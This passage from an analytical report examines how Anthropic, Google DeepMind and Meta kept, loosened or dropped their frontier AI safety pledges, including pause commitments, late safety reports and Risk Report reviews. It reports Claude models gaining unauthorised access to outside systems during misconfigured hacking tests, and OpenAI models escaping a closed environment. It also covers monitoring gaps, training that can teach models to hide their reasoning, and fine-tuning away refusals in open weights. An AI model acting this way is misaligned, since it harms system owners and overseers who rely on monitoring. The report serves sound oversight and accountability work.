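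Anthropic also had a problem with exit agreements, though a smaller one than OpenAI's. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to shares employees had already earned, that it was removing them, and that it would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. A lapse that was previously a matter of employment practice would therefore now breach a commitment.

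### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, so it applied them as a precaution, which a cautious reading of the if-then rules required.

The same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company's policy in force in May 2025 contained no public definition of ASL-4. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before getting close to it. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely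 replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and that these were still missing.

The release of Opus 4 did not breach Anthropic's commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because the company had dropped that commitment seven weeks earlier. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records a decision on 31 March 2025 "not to maintain" it, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Lovely's complaint that Anthropic made the change quietly is more convincing. He found that the main version history on the company's website did not mention the change, and that readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it.

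Anthropic made the second change on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security was supposed to protect a model's weights from a list of possible thieves that excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic amended a footnote so that the list now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting round the model's filters, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk.

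This change weakened the policy, and its timing makes it look as if Anthropic changed the rule to suit the product. A later account by Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, partly supports that suspicion. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that some people at the company had believed ASL-3 meant stopping even skilled employees with authorised access, which he thought was unrealistic in the time they had. Others had always understood the target to be lower, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower target. On the stricter reading, Anthropic would probably have breached its policy by releasing Opus 4 if it had not changed the footnote.

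### The end of the pause pledge

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy for automating entry-level AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do in such a case, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

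Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split Anthropic's old tiered requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and plans for Anthropic itself. The recommendations still describe what would keep catastrophic risk low, including security that can withstand well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

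Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. "Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

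Anthropic has promised no delay in the important case between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. That is roughly how the industry looks today. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, and that the change concerned what it would do about future models.

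#### The argument from competition

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME. He said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense in a competitive market, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him as saying that making them was pointless "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

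In the policy, Anthropic argues more fully that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The pause could then leave everyone less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of the problem.

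OpenAI's clause of April 2025 rests on similar reasoning, but it applies only after a rival's careless release. Anthropic removed the general obligation outright.

#### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky had helped METR invent this type of policy in 2023, and he led the rewrite. He argued mainly that the old rules were damaging the company's judgment. People inside Anthropic generally understood the next thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection in that time without halting development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company".

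As a result, he wrote, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls. The admission of this pressure is still remarkable because it comes from the person who worked most closely on the rules. It also concerns a weakness that every framework of this kind shares, since the company judges its own test results and has an interest in avoiding bad ones.

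He also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can prove neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic had been in it since May 2025, when it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that stopped work in the grey zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

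On whether Anthropic had broken its word, Karnofsky maintained that the policy had always contained language allowing the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the promise was unconditional, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

#### What the critics answered

The critic who had talked to Anthropic employees about the frontier replied that they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and that none had said it depended on what other companies did. He argued that if Anthropic had intended this, it could have written it into the rule. Another commenter wrote that people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the if-then structure that was the point of the policy, and that some had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky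 answered that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

The critics have the stronger argument about the impression Anthropic gave. It described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy", so people had good reason to take it as one. Karnofsky is right on the formal question, however. Anthropic had reserved the power to amend the policy, used that power openly and published its reasons, so the change weakened the policy but did not breach it, though that distinction matters little to anyone who had relied on the pledge.

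It is harder for Anthropic to explain why it didn't keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came. Karnofsky thought keeping it would leave staff with two incompatible plans, and that dropping the rule at the last moment would teach other companies to drop theirs as soon as they became inconvenient. But an exception forces a company to declare publicly that conditions have become dangerous, a duty it avoids by removing the rule in advance. Anthropic kept part of that duty. If it ever justifies a risky model by pointing to its competitors, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission.

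Critics also objected that Anthropic treated political will as something it couldn't influence. One argued that the company should say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable, because doing so could help create the political support it regretted lacking. A defender replied that publishing risks, stating what the whole industry would need to do and inviting outside reviewers were ways of doing that. Another commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic went public. Their financial interest doesn't refute the argument, but it is a good reason to want someone else to check it.

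Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless. That goes too far, but the pause pledge Anthropic signed as part of the Seoul commitments has no exception for reckless competitors. Although version 3.0 of the policy does not itself break that pledge, it sets out a procedure by which Anthropic could.

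### A separate document for the law

California's SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, which deals with the company's legal duties. The Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document that Anthropic calls voluntary. In version 3.0 of the policy, the company says it wants to keep the policy "focused on our most central measures" and not expand it to cover every obligation.

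Critics say this arrangement gives the state a less substantial document to enforce. If Anthropic published no Risk Report for a year, it would break its policy, but the Attorney General could act on that only if the compliance framework contained the same promise. OpenAI's two documents create the same problem, as the dispute over its missing risk tiers showed.

Keeping the policy separate from the legal framework probably made little difference to the pause pledge. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the day of the change, well within SB 53's deadline, so it could have lawfully dropped the pledge even if the policy had been its legal framework. The legal framework must also be broader in one respect, because California's definition of "catastrophic risk" includes much smaller disasters than the policy's. Anthropic uses the term in the policy for the very worst outcomes,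 such as threats to human existence.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the new rules

Version 3.0 ran into difficulty almost immediately. It requires Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changes the risks when it publicly deploys one significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic published that discussion for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026, when it announced the model and gave more than 40 organisations access.

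A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* (2026), argues that Anthropic's discussion of the model's risks came too late. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners were already using the model, and Anthropic said in its announcement that many of them had been doing so "for several weeks". If giving the model to 40 outside organisations was a public deployment, then giving it to a dozen of the world's largest companies seems to be one too. Anthropic's system card implies that the duty to publish arose with the April release, but the policy never defined public deployment.

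The post makes a second, weaker charge. Anthropic also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. Employees had been using Mythos since 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect, which would put the earliest possible deadline in late March. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", and it is unclear whether that increase is "significant". The policy also set no deadline for making that determination, so the 30-day period might never begin.

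The author thinks Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment and is unsure about the internal one. That seems right. The delay did little obvious harm, but the commitment was checkable and only six weeks old. On 26 May Anthropic revised the policy again and, among other things, "refined" its approach to updates on individual models. As in 2024, Anthropic changed the wording of a rule soon after it had trouble following it.

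### Tests with a live internet connection

On 30 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three incidents. It later found a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its products.

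OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment, but someone had left Claude's environment open, and Claude had been told that its targets were not real. Claude's incidents are therefore weaker evidence of a misbehaving model, though that difference may not matter to the owners of the targeted systems.

The incidents are stronger evidence about Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. The fourth turned up in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR. It had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It says it has notified everyone affected.

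Whether this amounts to a shortfall depends on which promise applies. In version 3.0, Anthropic planned to keep and analyse records of all critical development work, which it called "eyes on everything", but this was a goal with no penalty for missing it. No clear commitment covered how a partner's test was set up.

### METR's reviews

Version 3.0 did add a plan for outside experts to read the unredacted Risk Reports and publish their opinions. METR has been the main reviewer. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For example, METR thought a staff survey on how much the models helped with research was too small and too coarsely worded to show much about the overall risk.

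Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August. In it, the company argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also disclosed some embarrassing facts, as the policy requires. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, these included a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. Such training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking, and its written reasoning is one of the few things that monitors can read.

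In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version made them think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

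The reviewers worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR's verdict doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, because the company had promised to report its reasoning, not to prove it correct. But someone who read only the public text would have thought better of the monitoring than the reviewers did.

#### The speed of research

In November METR examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. The company's policy sets a threshold for this at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which compares the two versions, Anthropic was less certain in the private one. It estimated a factor of just under two and thought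 this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. Its own estimate for October was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the gain.

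Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets.

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and given the range, nobody could have said with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The difference in wording is more serious, because Anthropic had committed to making its Risk Reports "direct, candid, and informative" but gave the public a firmer answer than it gave METR. The lapse is best classed as disputed, because the public sentence was a fair statement of the company's central estimate.

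Anthropic changed its position within days, announcing on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, so Anthropic did not concede in the announcement that the August report was wrong.

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that closely resembled the new one. It was one of the two thresholds that Karnofsky expected to force a pause or slowdown. Nine months after removing the pledge, Anthropic reported crossing the new threshold, but its policy no longer required it to stop.

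### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic did slow down, however. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. He said it had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

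Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and none of the conditions in version 3.0 clearly required it. Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit. The delay is therefore good evidence that the company's leaders will accept some commercial cost for safety, and it fits Karnofsky's claim that the company did not need a binding rule to act responsibly. But it offers little evidence that Anthropic keeps its commitments, because none of them covered this case and the company can end the delay whenever it chooses.

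Smaller-scale research is continuing in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

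## Where has Google DeepMind fallen short?

Google DeepMind, the part of Alphabet that builds the Gemini models, has fewer listed shortfalls than OpenAI or Anthropic. Two are disputes about late safety reports, and the rest are promises that Google loosened or withdrew.

| Date | What happened | Kind of shortfall | Google's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Weakening | Announced the change and defended it |
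| March–April 2025 | The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the release | Disputed lapse | Says it kept its commitments |
| September 2025 | The safety framework stopped mentioning a hold on development or release | Weakening | Expects the framework to "evolve substantially" |
| February 2026 | An updated Deep Think mode came out a week before any card covering it | Disputed lapse | Says it ran extra tests |
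| April 2026 | Google added a condition to its rule on re-evaluating models | Weakening, alongside stricter rules | Describes it as "more detail" |

### What Google promised

Google signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Under the White House commitments, it agreed to report each major new model's safety tests, its limitations and the results of attacks by testers. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, add that Google accepted a similar duty in October 2023 under a voluntary G7 code. In Seoul, it also promised to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments help to assess its models' risks.

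Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its capability thresholds are called critical capability levels, and each has an earlier "alert threshold". In version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind committed to assessing every new frontier model at its first release, and later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

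Under that rule, Google does not have to repeat the steps of an assessment if the previous one "is still appropriate", and Google decides whether it is. The rule requires Google to carry out the assessment but not to publish it.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It called the model "experimental" and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming".

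The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had taken 23 days to publish its card for Deep Research. Google's card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments. It said a fuller technical report would follow once the model was generally available, and published that report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June.

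Google had less of an excuse than OpenAI had with GPT-4.1. It was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model available, so the White House commitment covered the model on either reading of "current industry frontier". Google could still point out that the commitment has no deadline, or argue that an experimental model had not really been released. The second argument is weak because the public could already use the model, and PauseAI, a campaign group, notes that the "Preview" version available when the card came out was essentially the same model.

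The first card did not mention outside testers. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter organised by PauseAI and published on 29 August 2025. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name its outside testers and say when each had tested the model.

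A spokesperson told TIME "We're fulfilling our public commitments" and said that Google's models undergo checks "including by UK AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute, "as part of our development process". But Google also told the magazine that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model on 25 March. The reply left a misleading impression, because checks that begin after a release can't inform the decision to release.

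PauseAI was fair to accuse Google of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul promise to assess risks, because Google says it tested the model beforehand and the text sets no deadline for a report. The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google took five months to say publicly whether any government had tested the model, and naming a public institute was unlikely to reveal a trade secret. However, the Seoul text doesn't expressly require names, so whether this was a lapse remains disputed.

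Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that same month, and its separate *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers the tests for severe dangers. Mowshowitz complained that the outside testers were still anonymous.

### The Deep Think dispute

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini uses more computing power on a question before answering. An earlier version had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August 2025. But Google published no card when it released a major update to Ultra subscribers and selected researchers on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

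The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests and that they showed the model was fit for release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that users had therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

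That inference is almost certainly right. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says Google also corrected its first statement. The scores support the inference too. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% on the same test without Deep Think. If Deep Think was running on 3.1 Pro, about 46 of the 53.5 points it gained over Gemini 3 Pro came from the new model, and only 7.5 from the extra thinking.

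Google's first answer had some justification, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. But this doesn't help Google much, since the re-evaluation rule was written for later versions of an existing model.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, offered a more interesting defence before the connection with 3.1 Pro was known. He argued that a model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to run it, and that outsiders could already get more out of existing models by building their own systems around them. He concluded that companies should test each model as if a user might spend $1,000, for example, on a single task. Releasing a mode like Deep Think would then add little new risk. This is a good criticism of how every developer tests its models, but it doesn't excuse Google, because most of the improvement apparently came from a new model.

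Whether Google broke its framework depends on when it finished testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", in which the model reached no critical capability level. If Google finished that evaluation before 12 February, it followed its rule but told nobody the results. If it finished afterwards, it broke the rule, unless the older assessment was still good enough. Google's second reply suggests that at least some tests came first, but the card gives only the month.

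The results make it hard to argue that the older assessment was good enough:

- **Hacking.** The new model was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed the alert threshold.
- **AI research.** Its average score on a set of research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27. On one task it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94.
- **Awareness of its situation.** It succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. One concerned how often humans were overseeing it.

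The changes did not make the model dangerous by Google's standards, and Deep Think mode added no hacking ability. But they were in the areas the framework covers. Mowshowitz reports that Google maintained the improvement had not technically triggered the framework's requirements.

Google may have broken California law by releasing the Deep Think update without a card, because SB 53's rule requiring same-day reports had taken effect six weeks earlier. If the update was the first release of a new frontier model, Google's report was a week late.

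### Changes to the framework

On 17 April 2026, two months after the dispute, Google published version 3.1 of the framework. The old rule required a new assessment after any material increase in performance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now requires one only if the company also believes that the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. Version 3.0 had given this concern only as the reason for the rule.

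The new wording makes a decision like the one on Deep Think much easier to defend. The wording is sensible in that a model that gets better at abstract puzzles isn't necessarily more dangerous, and Google says it may run lighter tests to check. But Google did not list the extra condition among its changes, citing only "more detail on our risk management process". Anthropic also changed rules soon after having trouble following them.

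Other parts of version 3.1 are stricter. Google added lower thresholds for "significant" harm, including one for models that might evade human oversight, and recommended stronger security against theft by insiders and outsiders. It also removed the words "for example" from the conditions under which it accepts a model's risks, so they read more like requirements. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the think tank GovAI judged the update an improvement overall but objected that Google still doesn't say who can block a release or when it will bring in outside experts.

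Google's promise to pause has become vaguer. The first two versions of its framework mentioned putting deployment or development on hold if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold, but they still imply one, because Google must judge the risk acceptable before it releases a model or develops it further. METR therefore still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Google among the companies that have weakened or voided their pause pledges, and urges it to reverse the change.

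Even the implied pause depends partly on competitors. Google may consider its security adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, and may conclude that a release adds little risk if comparable models already have few safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 clause has tighter conditions.

### The dropped weapons pledge

In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles by arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI. Because Google withdrew the promise openly, it weakened its commitment rather than breaking it, but the promise was one of the clearest limits the company had set itself.

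A former employee claims in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google later signed a deal with the Pentagon that placed no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI. According to the essay, senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and the author sent Hassabis a proposal that went to policy staff and came to nothing. These are one person's allegations, and the managers' assurances were internal. If the account of the contract is accurate, the deal would have contradicted Google's 2018 pledge, which was no longer in force.

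### How Google documented Gemini 4

Google's reporting has improved markedly since its six-page model card of 2025. With Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which is more than 90 pages long. It also published a model card and a post on its approach to safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), both dated 13 October.

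The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google also assessed whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests, and whether people could lose control of it. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. A substantial acceleration would put Google at one of its own critical capability levels. Like Anthropic's estimate, Google's finding rests largely on the company's own information.

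A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed within weeks. Google announced it on 28 October, promoting its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities" (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*), and made it generally available on 10 November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, had no entry for Carbon in a version running to 5 November. That isn't a lapse in itself, because general release was still five days away.

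### Why is Google's list shorter?

Better conduct explains part of it. The reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are much fuller than the one the parliamentarians protested. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google also hasn't written a separate framework for legal compliance, a choice the GovAI reviewer tentatively welcomed.

The wording of Google's promises probably explains more. Anthropic's discussion of Claude Mythos Preview could count as late because the company had promised to publish one at a particular point. Google's framework contains no comparable promise, so Google didn't clearly breach it by going a week without publishing a card for Deep Think. Google also commits to reviewing its compliance at least once a year, but not to publishing what it finds, so outsiders would probably never have known if it had made small testing errors like the four Anthropic reported in 2024.

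Whether Google gets enough scrutiny is harder to judge. It has drawn outside attention, with sixty parliamentarians signing a letter about one late document and the Midas Project pursuing the company over Deep Think within days. But critics can examine only what a company discloses. When Google released Deep Think without a model card, Nathan Calvin of Encode warned of "really bad incentives" if companies that publish nothing "get a free pass" while those that disclose risks face criticism.

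## Where has Meta fallen short, and how did open weights matter?

Meta has a shorter list of shortfalls than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and none of them is a clear breach. Until 2026, Meta, unlike the other three, let anyone download the weights of its best models, which limits what a developer can promise about safety.

| Date | What happened | Kind of shortfall | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|---|
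| March 2025 | Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee | None, since no safety commitment covered it | Calls the former employee's book false and defamatory |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 came out with few results from tests for severe dangers | Possible shortfall | Says it ran the tests |
| April 2026 | A new framework dropped the words "we will stop development" | Weakening, alongside stricter rules | Calls the new version "more rigorous" |
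| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open came out before its full evaluation report | Possible shortfall | Published a model card and promised the report "soon" |

### What open weights rule out

Suppose Halden AI, the invented company from the first section, publishes H4's weights instead of running the model on its own servers. A user can copy H4 to a private computer and leave out the filter that Halden tested for 200 hours. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means briefly training it further, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Halden can't see any of this or close the user's account. If Halden discovers a month later that its tests missed something, it can't withdraw the model.

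*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern open models, also notes that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get round the built-in safeguards. Users trick closed models too, but the developer can watch for attacks and repair the filter. According to a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, some experts worry that "indiscriminate and untraceable distribution" of weights could help people who want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

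A licence doesn't prevent misuse of open weights. Meta's Llama licence banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, but it had no technical means of stopping it.

A developer of open models therefore has to keep nearly all its safety promises before release. It can promise to test a model and withhold it if it's dangerous, but it can't credibly promise to monitor every user or cut off those who misuse it. It also needs to test the model with its safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that developers typically tested only the safety-trained version, and cites Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example.

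Open weights let outsiders run their own tests instead of relying on the company's report, but once the weights are released, the company can no longer act on what they find.

### The framework of February 2025

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in early February 2025, in time for the Seoul deadline. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it sorted models into three levels:

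- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant help towards any of the catastrophes on Meta's list, so Meta can release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant help. Meta limits access inside the company and does not release the model until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. In that case, Meta wrote, "we will stop development".

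At the Critical level, Meta would also limit access to a few experts and protect the model against theft, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*.

This was an unusually clear pledge to pause, but its trigger was hard to reach. A model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack if the attacker could carry it out with another tool. In Halden's trial, H4 raised the average score by 27 points. If a rival's chatbot raised it by 25, H4 would hardly be unique, however dangerous both models were. Those other tools would include Meta's own earlier releases, which nobody can withdraw.

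### What Meta published about Llama 4

Meta released the first Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights in April 2025. The model card came out on time, unlike Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a few weeks earlier, but it said little about severe dangers. Meta wrote that it had tested whether the models could help with cyberattacks and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable a catastrophe. It also described tests related to chemical and biological weapons but did not give the results.

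The card had no scores for either danger and did not assign the models to any of the framework's three levels. Meta also did not report how the models behaved after fine-tuning to remove their safeguards, which matters most for an open release.

Meta's framework did not require it to publish any of this. The White House commitment on reports went further, though it let companies leave out details that would be irresponsible to disclose. In the card, Meta disclosed that it had tested whether the model could help with biological weapons, but not what it had found. Leaving out the results defeats much of the purpose of a report, though Meta could argue that describing the tests was enough.

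### The move to closed models

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, and kept its weights private. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Meta still released some models openly. In August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In October it kept its most advanced system, Muse Wonder, closed and released an open version of Muse Spark.

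Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Moving away from open weights does not break a safety commitment, because releasing them was a product strategy. If anything, it allows Meta to promise more, because with a closed model the company can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model.

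### The framework of April 2026

Meta announced a new safety framework on the same day as Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", and in several respects it is.

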